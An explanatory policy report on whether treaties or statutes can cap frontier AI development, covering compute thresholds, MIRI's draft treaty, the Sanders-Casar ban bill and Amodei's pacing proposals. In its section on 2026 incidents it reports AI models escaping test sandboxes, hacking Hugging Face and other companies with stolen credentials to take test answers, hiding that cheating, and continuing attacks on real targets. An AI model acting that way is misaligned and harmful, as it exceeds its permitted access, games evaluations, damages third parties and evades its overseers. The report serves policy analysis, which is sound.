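# Whether a single treaty or statute can fix limits on frontier AI development

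## What treaties and statutes do, and what limiting frontier AI would mean

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work of building them. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, do most of that work. During 2026 legislators, campaigners and even some heads of those companies proposed laws and international agreements that would slow the work, cap it, or forbid its most ambitious aim, superintelligence, which is AI that exceeds human ability across most cognitive tasks. Some of them want a treaty, a written agreement between states that binds them under international law. Others want a statute, a law that a legislature passes to bind the people and firms within its jurisdiction. Each has a gap that matters here, because treaties do not bind companies and statutes mostly do not apply abroad.

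### How a treaty comes to bind

Governments negotiate a treaty's text, and their representatives sign it. For most major treaties, signing does not yet oblige a state to carry out the terms. It shows that the state intends to join, and in the meantime the state must not act to defeat the treaty's purpose. A state formally consents by ratifying the treaty, normally only after approval at home. In the United States, the president needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present. Even after a state ratifies, the treaty may not be in force, because it takes effect only when the condition set in its text is met, often a certain number of ratifications.

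Years can pass between these steps. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which contains most of the rules just described, dates from 1969. It needed 35 states to join before it could enter into force, which it did in 1980. The United States signed it in 1970 but has never ratified it.

No legislature has authority over all countries, so a treaty binds only those that consent to it. If 190 countries ratified a ban on very large AI training runs and one country with plenty of advanced chips did not, the ban would leave that country legally free to continue such runs. Many treaties also let a party withdraw after giving notice.

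If France joined a treaty banning large training runs, the duty to stop them would fall on the French state, which would have to impose the ban on companies through its own law. Some constitutions let courts apply a ratified treaty directly, but a prohibition on firms still generally needs domestic legislation to define the offence, set the penalty and make an agency responsible for detecting violations. If a government fails to pass that legislation, the state breaches its obligation to other states, but a company that continues large training runs may not have broken any law.

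### How a statute binds

A statute can bind firms directly. The legislature writes the duty, an agency or prosecutor enforces it, and a court can fine the firm or order it to stop. But statutes are limited by territory, so a US law that can reach a laboratory in California cannot, for most purposes, reach one in Hangzhou.

A state can extend the reach of its laws beyond its borders by regulating what its own citizens do abroad, controlling exports, or setting conditions for selling in its market. The European Union's AI Act uses market conditions, covering companies anywhere in the world that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU. This gives the EU leverage over firms that want European customers, but a firm that trains a model elsewhere and never offers it in the EU largely escapes the Act.

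### What a law could limit

The easiest thing to put a number on is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. Engineers count these in floating-point operations, or FLOP. For the usual kind of language model a rough estimate is

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data. A model with a trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of data would take 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³, or about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If 50,000 chips each sustained 10¹⁵ operations a second, the job would last four weeks.

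A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which some rule applies. A true limit on compute would forbid training runs above the threshold, but the rule can also be less strict. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk and gives its developer extra duties, such as testing the model and reporting serious incidents, but it still lets the developer train a model of any size.

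Lawmakers could instead limit a system's capabilities, however it acquired them. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a US bill of September 2026, would outlaw systems able to subvert shutdown commands, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. OpenAI has endorsed the general idea, arguing in its November 2026 statement *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Such a rule targets the danger more directly than a count of operations does, but it relies on testing for the capability, and a test can miss it.

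A limit could also apply to research. The usual candidate is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their more capable successors, with little or no human involvement. The worry is that if each model builds a better one, the speed of human researchers would no longer limit how fast AI advances or how fast problems develop. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes AI systems as already automating AI research and development. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, called for a halt to recursive self-improvement on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning think tank. Any drafter would have to decide how much human involvement takes a company outside the definition. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe recursive self-improvement as AI helping to build new models with "little human involvement",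 while stricter definitions require none.

Of these limits, only limits on release have a recent American precedent. In June 2026 the Trump administration issued an export-control directive to prevent foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. AP's *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026) reported that Anthropic complied by taking both offline. The controls took effect on 12 June and the Commerce Department ended them on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. The directive restricted access to finished models and did not cap training.

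Companies use new models on their own code and research before releasing them, though, so a law might restrict internal use. For example, it might bar employees from putting a new model to work on the company's systems until an outside body has tested it. A law might also limit the speed of development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a markedly more capable model to improve the next generation, and that a regulator be able to extend the wait. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), the wait is meant to give human researchers time to study the new model.

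### Caps, pauses, bans and delays

People often use these words loosely, and a company would feel the difference between them. The rules below are illustrations.

| Form | Example of a rule | When the work may go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Cap | No training run may exceed 10²⁷ FLOP | Immediately, if it stays under the number |
| Pause | No training run above 10²⁶ FLOP may start until a new agency has issued safety rules | Once the agency has issued them |
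| Ban | Nobody may build superintelligence | Never, unless the law changes |
| Required delay | A company must wait 60 days before using a new model to develop its successor | After the wait, every time |

One instrument can contain several of these. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced development until a new federal agency was running and had rules in place. Lawyers and policy analysts would call the end point of the pause a relaxation condition, meaning one that, once met, allows a limit to rise or lapse. The wording of this condition can matter a great deal, because a pause whose condition nobody can satisfy is a ban in practice.

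### Three meanings of "fix"

Fixing a limit can mean writing down what is forbidden, for whom and from when. It can also mean ensuring that those who would rather cross the limit do not, or settling the dispute that made people want one.

American Prohibition shows that a law can set an exact limit without securing full compliance or ending the dispute over whether the limit should exist. The Eighteenth Amendment banned the making and sale of "intoxicating liquors", and in 1919 Congress passed the Volstead Act to enforce it, with a ceiling of 0.5 percent alcohol. The economists Jeffrey Miron and Jeffrey Zwiebel later estimated that drinking fell at first to about 30 percent of its earlier level, then rose to 60 or 70 percent of that level within several years. People kept arguing over whether the state should stop adults drinking, and the country repealed the amendment in 1933.

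The dispute over AI is partly about facts, such as how likely a given system is to escape control, and more evidence could narrow that part. The rest is about what matters and what risk is acceptable, which agreement on the facts would not settle. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) quotes Amodei, who runs a company that builds AI, as putting the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four. It also quotes Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, who compares the companies' pursuit of superintelligence to Russian roulette. Better forecasting might change Amodei's estimate, but it could not establish what number would be low enough, or who is entitled to accept the risk on everyone else's behalf.

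### Why the question became pressing in 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The company had been running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can carry out advanced cyberattacks, and had reduced the models' usual refusals to measure their full ability. The test machines had no direct internet connection, and their only network access was through an internal proxy for installing software packages.

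According to OpenAI (2026), the models used a previously unknown flaw in the proxy to get out of the test environment. They moved through the company's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, broke in using stolen credentials and other previously unknown flaws, and took the answers from its production database. Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the intrusion on its own servers, and announced it before OpenAI publicly identified its models as the source.

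Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorized access to outside organizations. In one, a model published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it in about an hour. The company had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration at a testing contractor gave it to them. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) classes the episodes as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, meaning their fidelity to what their developers intend. That reading is fair but incomplete, because the oldest of the three models kept attacking after recognizing that its target was real, and only the newest stopped when it reached that conclusion.

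Other disclosures followed. Meta announced in August that one of its models had hacked another company during testing, also after a configuration error (Reuters, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). Anthropic found a fourth case. Google confirmed that its Gemini model had got into three companies' systems during a test in May. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, described the episode on a blog.

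Some of the incidents are weaker evidence for limits than others, because competent network configuration would have prevented them without slowing anybody's research. OpenAI's is harder to dismiss, since the isolation was in place and the models got through it. All of the incidents happened in testing, which matters for drafting any law. OpenAI described the more capable of the models it named as a research prototype that it never intended to release, so a statute that governed only public release would not have covered that experiment.

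By September, heads of government were discussing the subject. When the UN General Assembly opened, Finland and Norway led a group of 22 states in declaring that humans must keep control of AI, and Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing". Aguirre recounts that President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Amodei published an essay that month calling for a slowdown, and Lotz (2026) reported a sequel on 30 November in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. In early December, a new group called Irreplaceable began campaigning to halt all frontier development, modeled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. In a September poll cited by AP, 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast.

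### What is in force in December 2026

No treaty or national statute now in force caps the development of frontier AI. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, opened for signature in 2024, covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but does not limit what anyone may build. The EU's compute threshold triggers duties but does not prohibit training.

In the United States, the ban on superintelligence remains a proposal. Several other bills are circulating in Congress, but as of 4 December there was no clear consensus on which ideas could pass. Crowell & Moring's law firm outlook, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain because Democrats will control both chambers from January while a Republican president will still hold the veto. The White House Accord that six companies signed in September is voluntary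 and, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), creates no new regulatory requirements.

California, New York and Illinois have gone further than Congress by passing transparency laws for frontier developers. Such laws require companies to publish descriptions of their safety practices, but a company that does so can continue building. Amodei, whose company supported all three laws, argued in June that more binding regulation was now needed.

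Companies have placed some limits on their own development. Anthropic has postponed the start of its next model's pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January 2027. It is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained frontier model in research to make the next generation more capable. Mynavi News reports that Anthropic may postpone the January start again if its safety and security work falls short, a decision that rests with the company.

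## The case for one international treaty

If Anthropic postpones a training run, its competitors can continue theirs. Campaigners for an international treaty think a government that stops alone has the same problem. In late 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimated in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. They estimated that if China also stopped but no one enforced the halt in other countries, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. The four researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, and their paper contains the most detailed draft so far of a treaty to halt frontier AI.

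### Why supporters want every state inside

Companies build AI models with an automated training process that sets billions or trillions of numerical values, instead of having engineers write the model's behavior line by line. Developers cannot tell from those values what the model will try to do. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argued in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Persuasion, June 2026) that AI's abilities are growing much faster than anyone's understanding of how to control them. If a company built a superintelligence it could not control, people in every country would be in danger, including those whose governments had forbidden the work.

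Supporters add that no state would gain from a superintelligence. A government may want warheads, however dangerous they are to everyone else, because it keeps control of the ones it builds. Miotti expects a superintelligence to pursue its own objectives instead. Lord Hunt, a member of Britain's upper house, grants that the big military powers have a clear incentive to seek a decisive advantage. But in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, he argues that they could lose control of their own military systems, which is in no nation's interest.

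No government would choose that outcome, but one might well choose the gamble. Suppose a government puts the chance of losing control at p, values winning the race at V more than a halt by everyone, and counts a catastrophe as L worse than a halt. It does better by racing if

(1 − p) × V > p × L

At a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, a state should prefer the halt only if the catastrophe would be more than nine times as bad as victory would be good. Scher and colleagues think human extinction is easily that bad. At a 1 percent chance, the catastrophe would have to be more than 99 times as bad. Some people doubt it would happen at all, and Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a reply to Miotti, calls the danger a science-fiction trope. So the claim that no state gains depends on what each state's leaders believe about the risk.

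Even leaders who accept the danger may keep going if they expect their rivals to, because stopping alone would give up their lead without removing the threat. Hunt recounts that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said at Davos in early 2026 that he would support a pause if other companies and countries joined in. A treaty would let each of them stop on the condition that the others do too. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) adds that one government would struggle to check compliance alone because the supply chain for AI hardware is global.

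### MIRI's draft, article by article

MIRI published the draft in November 2025, and Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) presented it again in the proceedings of IASEAI, a conference on AI safety and ethics. The draft has fifteen articles, each with commentary.

Under Article I, a state promises not to develop superintelligence and to prevent anyone in its territory from doing so. Article II defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. An accuser would rarely have to prove that a system met this high standard, because the same article presumes that anyone who breaks the training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence.

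Article III makes the United States and China the first members of an Executive Council that acts only by consensus. Each can also veto decisions of the Coalition Technical Body, the agency that would run the system from day to day. An earlier version, If Anyone Builds It's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, had a council of fifteen, with five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and most decisions needed only a majority. The smaller council could act faster and reflects which countries lead in AI. But Article XIV lets its members amend the agreement by themselves, so a country such as France could join and later be bound by an amendment it had never approved.

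The training limits are in Article IV.

| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Report beforehand, use only approved techniques, and get written approval from US and Chinese inspectors |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden, unless the agency grants an exemption |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model that predates the agreement | Forbidden, unless the agency grants an exemption |

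These limits would require developers to train new models with less compute than they already use. The paper estimates that developers had trained 50 to 100 models above the 10²⁴ FLOP limit by mid-2025. The trillion-parameter example in the previous section, at 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, is 120 times that limit. People could keep using existing models. The paper favors limiting what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so it limits the number of training operations instead and sets that limit low.

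Articles V to VII cover chips, which are easier to find than software. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a facility the state had declared to the agency. States would have 120 days to find and register such clusters. Scher and colleagues chose 16 partly because that many chips would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. A data center with 100,000 H100s could cross the prohibited threshold in under three hours, so occasional inspections would not be enough.

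The agency would monitor declared data centers continuously, and operators would have to switch off any chips whose use it could not verify. It would also track new chips from the factory onward. Few companies make the critical hardware. Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan fabricates most of the advanced ones, and only ASML in the Netherlands builds the most advanced machines TSMC needs.

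Better methods would gradually weaken a limit on compute. By one estimate, the number of operations needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. After t years at that rate, a training run at the limit C would achieve what a run of 3ᵗ × C would have achieved at the start. After four years, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would match an initial run of about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

To stop that, Article VIII restricts research into more capable or efficient general-purpose AI, training spread across unmonitored sites, and better AI chips. The agency would allow some of this work under supervision and prohibit the rest. Nobody could fund, teach or publish prohibited research, and Article IX requires each state to have its own agency that can punish violators. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about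 5,000 technical staff, few enough to track. However, a handful of people pursuing a different approach on ordinary computers would be much harder to notice.

### One training run under the draft

A hypothetical French company has 512 H100s and wants to train a general-purpose model with 20 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens of text. By the formula in the previous section, the run needs 6 × 2 × 10¹⁰ × 2 × 10¹², or 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP. At the speed assumed in the paper, it would take five or six days.

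The company first has to account for its chips. France records in its register the cluster's location, the number and type of chips, their serial numbers and how they are connected. Because the cluster is small, the chips probably have to move to a larger monitored data center. The company still owns them and uses them remotely.

The planned run falls between the two thresholds, so France reports it to the agency before it starts. The report includes all the training code and data, and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors then visit the data center to check that the code uses only techniques on the agency's approved list. Either side can refuse the run or demand changes, and Article IV sets no deadline for their answer. The agency also shares what it learns with both governments, which a company with valuable trade secrets might find hard to accept.

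Suppose the engineers have invented a more efficient way to train. The inspectors refuse because it is not on the list of approved methods. The company may also face further trouble, because a new method could be evidence of forbidden research. If the company goes back to an approved method and both inspectors sign, training can begin. The agency can ask for copies of the model during training and halt the run if the model shows worrying abilities.

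If the company had planned to use 10 trillion tokens, the run would have needed 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The inspectors could not have approved that, so the company would have needed a special exemption from the agency.

### Violators and outsiders

Under Article XI, a state that suspects another of cheating raises the matter directly with that state, which has five days to explain. If that fails, the Executive Council can order closer monitoring, require the state to give up hardware, or call for sanctions. Article X provides for inspections of suspected sites within 24 hours of the council's decision.

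But the council in the later draft acts by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory or a finding against itself. In the earlier, fifteen-seat version, a majority could have ordered the inspection. Under the later draft, each country would rely mainly on its own intelligence services to detect violations by the other.

Article XII also lets a state act alone on credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence. It should normally try sanctions and diplomacy first. As a last resort, it may sabotage or seize chips, or bomb a data center, and the other parties promise not to retaliate. This threat might deter a small country, but it is much less believable between the two states best able to break the agreement, because both are nuclear powers.

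The same article covers states that never joined, which the agreement cannot bind. The proposed legal basis is the right of self-defense in the UN Charter, but international lawyers disagree about whether that right covers a threat that has not yet become an attack. Denying outsiders chips has a stronger legal basis. MIRI argues that a coalition controlling advanced chips, chip factories and cloud computing could work without every country, in response to critics who fear that holdouts would overtake the members. The agreement also makes leaving difficult by requiring a departing state to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters.

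### A narrower ban and a conditional treaty

Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, also proposed a compute limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, the same figure MIRI chose two years later, and called for regulation above 10²¹ FLOP. States would review the limit every year in Geneva. The draft left the choice of enforcement agency to later negotiations.

Miotti's 2026 case focuses on superintelligence. The June article asks the United States to ban it at home and then negotiate an international prohibition, backed by export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, published in September, Miotti argues that slowing development would do nothing about the threat of extinction, and that a ban could leave other AI development free to continue. ControlAI has shared a draft bill with congressional offices in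 both parties. In Britain, Alex Sobel MP introduced a bill on 8 September that would ban superintelligence and require the government to seek an international agreement.

A ban on superintelligence alone would restrict industry much less than MIRI's draft, and it has supporters as far apart politically as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. It would be harder to enforce, though, because inspectors who find a large data center cannot tell from the outside whether the model being trained there will be superintelligent. Miotti's June article relies on the visibility of data centers and names no threshold. Enforcers would still need a rule about which training runs to stop, probably a compute threshold or a test of capabilities.

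Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty that allows large training runs under supervision. Above a compute threshold, government AI safety institutes would examine a model during development, with access to its inner workings, and accredited private auditors would review the company's security and management. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, the states would have to make the company pause. These audits could have covered a research prototype like the one in OpenAI's July incident, if it was above the threshold. Scholefield and colleagues let the institutes set the threshold. The thresholds in the international proposals they review range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a factor of ten thousand.

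Their plan depends on tests that do not yet work well enough. Scholefield and colleagues themselves quote Britain's institute as saying that evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. The plan also leaves the burden of proof unclear. One sentence requires the institutes to be convinced that a model poses no unacceptable risk, while the next calls for a pause if they determine that it does. Many models would have neither convincing evidence of safety nor proof of danger, so work on them would stop under the first standard and continue under the second. MIRI's draft avoids the problem above 10²⁴ FLOP by forbidding the training run before there is anything to test, but this would also stop models that would have been harmless.

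### What the authors concede

The paper acknowledges that under a treaty the world would lose some useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections could leak secrets, and governments would gain powers they could abuse. The authors think an uncontrolled race would be worse in every way that matters to them, including the concentration of power.

They also say that the political will does not exist. But by September 2026, the chief executives of two leading AI companies had told the UN Security Council that they were willing to slow down and had urged governments to agree on global safety rules, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). They spoke a day after President Trump rejected international regulation. Senator Bernie Sanders had already called on Trump and Xi Jinping to negotiate a treaty that would pause advanced development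 and ban superintelligence, according to Zee News' *Senator Bernie Sanders urges Trump, Xi to ‘hit the brakes’ on AI* (2026).

The authors also worried that new technical methods could weaken their plan, though they believed it would be sufficient if states adopted it immediately. In 2025 they judged that existing models were not obviously able to do much to advance AI research. Once a model can, they wrote, governments must not only limit the training of new models but also control what people do with the ones they already have, which takes more intrusive monitoring. If AI systems are already automating AI research, as Anthropic says, the draft needs stronger controls than it originally contained.

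The treaty's proponents expect governments to adopt it in stages. MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, outlines one possible sequence. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI for attacks such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin tracking chips at home. They would then open secure channels between officials and warn each other of major training runs. After jointly testing verification, they would agree to binding limits, and other countries would then join.

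Building up to a treaty in smaller steps is easier to imagine than a sudden agreement, but it fits poorly with the argument for urgency. Scher and colleagues warn that delay lets hardware spread and brings secret facilities and new methods closer. The annotated draft on the If Anyone Builds It website went further and advised against taking smaller steps first, arguing that the situation was already out of hand. MIRI suggests that a crisis, a near miss or a surge of public support could speed up the process, though no one can control when these happen.

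### How many instruments the draft would need

The draft reads like a single treaty, but it says different agreements would probably cover different parts of it, as they do for nuclear weapons. One treaty set up the International Atomic Energy Agency, the Non-Proliferation Treaty deals with the spread of weapons, and others, such as START, limited the American and Russian arsenals.

The treaty text already relies on several separate instruments. It leaves many definitions and monitoring methods to annexes that nobody has written, and it obliges every state to pass or amend its own laws to punish forbidden research. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, would probably not be a party, so the text suggests a side arrangement like the one under which Taiwan accepts nuclear inspections. Miotti's plan also combines a national ban with agreements negotiated country by country.

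MIRI's draft centralizes the power to change the limits. That would help keep agreements and laws consistent, as long as the United States and China agreed. If they didn't, the agency's director-general could tighten a threshold in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

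## The case for one national statute

MIRI's proposed treaty would still need each member state to pass its own law before anyone could punish a company. Supporters of a national statute want to begin with that law. If Congress passed one, it would bind OpenAI and Anthropic even if no other country had agreed to limits.

### Why start at home

Most frontier developers are American. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the AI writer Alberto thinks two of them, Anthropic and OpenAI, dominate progress and expects the others to struggle to catch up. Most countries that might join a treaty have no frontier developer to restrain, while Congress already has authority over nearly every leading developer.

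Those companies are also competing mainly with each other. Amodei wrote in November that only a few months usually separate the top American labs, and that their lead over Chinese models is rarely more than six to 12 months, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). That is why he called Anthropic's six-week training delay "very substantial". A company that delays on its own loses ground first to its American rivals, and a national law can require all of them to wait.

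The companies could try to agree on limits privately, but a pact between rivals to hold back better products looks like a cartel, which antitrust law forbids. Amodei has acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support" (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). A statute avoids this problem because companies that obey the same law have not made a deal with each other.

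Voluntary promises have also done little so far. In a September press release, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar listed three. Meta had said it would "stop development" of technology it could not operate safely, OpenAI had said much the same, and Anthropic had committed in 2023 to pausing if its models outpaced its safeguards. Sanders and Casar wrote that none of the three companies had taken meaningful steps to keep its promise. Anthropic has since delayed a model, but it did so voluntarily.

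Supporters of a statute disagree about what it should require. Sanders and Casar want Congress to stop frontier development and permanently ban its end point, while Amodei wants Congress to slow development down.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced their bill on 3 September and published its text on 23 September. The bill would permanently ban anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence, and a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence would supervise the destruction of any that existed.

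*Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill would also pause work on "advanced" AI, which the bill's official summary defines as systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. That threshold is ten times MIRI's limit and the same as the EU's threshold for extra duties. The 50,000-chip cluster in the first section's example would reach it in just over two days.

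The pause would start at once and end when the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. That could take a long time. Congress created the Department of Homeland Security in November 2002, and most of its agencies moved in the following March, but they brought their staff and rules with them. A department of AI would have to hire most of its experts and write its rules from the beginning. A president could also prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, or shorten it by quickly filling them with people willing to write lenient rules.

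After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit a plan before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it publicly, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty, a legal action that forces a company to dissolve and give up its charter, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026).

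The department would also have to work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence. American companies would have to stop even if those negotiations failed. Casar told reporters that some people, including some in the tech industry, object to that requirement.

### Which systems the ban would cover

The sponsors changed their definition of superintelligence during September.

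| Document | Test of ability | Test of danger |
|---|---|---|
| Summary, 3 September | Matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or can easily be modified to do so | Can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by undermining the US government |
| Press release, 3 September | Surpasses human intelligence | Can overthrow human governments, or has abilities such as subverting shutdown commands |
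| Press release, 23 September | Exceeds human performance across most domains | Can destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government |

Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, has the widest wording. It would cover a system that only equals people, and one that a developer could easily upgrade to that level. It does not specify which people to compare the system with. Today's best models write most of the code at major AI companies, and Alberto cites the solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, as an example of how fast AI is advancing. These models match or beat a typical adult on a great many tasks, so by that comparison the summary's wording could have banned products already on sale. It probably would not have banned them if the comparison were with the best specialist in each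 field.

The later wording, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, is narrower because a system must do better than people in most domains. Current models would more likely fall outside it, although a prosecutor could still argue that they outperform the average adult. Stan describes the bill itself in similar terms.

However, a different part of the bill could cover current models. In Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), Del Schlangen points to the bill's list of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics". The bill would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of them, including inside a company. One is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Others include the ability to deceive humans, to modify the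 system's own functions, and to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

Schlangen notes that, according to the sponsors' press release, current models can hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI. He concludes that the bill would outlaw what the leading labs have already built, and that its criminal penalties would apply to reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. The wording he quotes makes that hard to dispute. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025. It also estimated that AI's contribution to research explained most of the acceleration.

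The sponsors may not intend a mass recall. Under their summary, the department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so a developer might be able to keep a model after removing the forbidden ones. That could work for some narrow skills, but it is much less clear how anyone would remove the ability to deceive people from a system that is good at conversation.

Casar has also said that the bill targets recursive self-improvement. Yet Schlangen found the term only once in the text, with no definition.

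### Amodei's plan to slow the work

Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, that he had become more worried because AI was starting to help build its own successors and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than a thousand agents took part in that attack and tried to hide their cheating. Amodei warned that within six to 12 months, more capable agents that behaved this way could build lasting networks of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

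The essay proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access, so that they can check how it trains and protects its models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law requires it.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, including China.

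Anthropic committed to the first step alone. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same within hours, and Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right, according to Financial Express' *We must slow the pace* (2026). Embedded evaluators might have helped in July, when OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach, by the sponsors' account.

The second part of the essay, published on 30 November, made five proposals for legislation, which Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) lists. Companies would have to assess the risks before training an advanced model or using it internally. Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block unsafe ones. Evaluators would work inside each company. A company would wait before using a powerful new model to develop its successor, and would have to meet set safety thresholds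 before going further.

These rules begin before release, so they would cover research prototypes like the one OpenAI never meant to publish. They also rely heavily on the company's honesty. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator thezvi doubts that any law can define a risk report that a determined company could not game, and notes that Anthropic already writes one safety framework for California's law and another for its own use. The essay also reports that the labs have not given embedded evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. A statute could require that access, but it would have to specify what an evaluator may see.

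Congress can preempt state laws, meaning it can stop states from making their own rules on a subject. Amodei argues that a federal AI law should mostly set minimum requirements and leave states free to go further. Under his proposal, companies would also remain liable for harm they caused through carelessness, even if they had complied with every rule.

OpenAI's statement from the same day, *People must remain in control of the future*, said its proposed limits on superintelligence should evolve. OpenAI had earlier asked for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. Sanders and Casar treat superintelligence as a line that nobody may ever cross, while a moving limit would allow some systems past it. A legislature would probably have to let an agency decide when to move the limit and on what evidence.

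### How the waiting period would work

Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. The wait is meant to stop a chain reaction in which each model quickly builds a better one. The *Technical primer* from the AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, gives a reason to look closely at each model first. The more of the research AI systems do, the more each generation shapes the next, so a flaw that people miss in one model could affect how it builds its successor.

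Suppose a company needs 180 days to develop its next model at the pace its old model allows. It has just trained a new model that makes the work s times as fast, but it must wait w days before using it. The company carries on with the old model during the wait and then switches, so the whole cycle takes

w + (180 − w) / s days

| Speed-up from the new model | No wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
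|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 90 days | 120 days | 135 days |
| 10 times | 18 days | 72 days | 99 days |
| 100 times | About 2 days | About 61 days | About 91 days |

The rule adds w × (1 − 1/s) days to each cycle, where w is the wait in days and s is how many times faster the new model makes research. If the new model doubles the pace, a 90-day wait adds 45 days, because the company still works at half the new pace while it waits. If the new model makes research a hundred times faster, the same wait adds 89 days and makes the cycle about 50 times as long. So the rule matters most when AI does most of the research. Anthropic's 14-day wait, which exempts safety work, would add only a week if the pace doubled.

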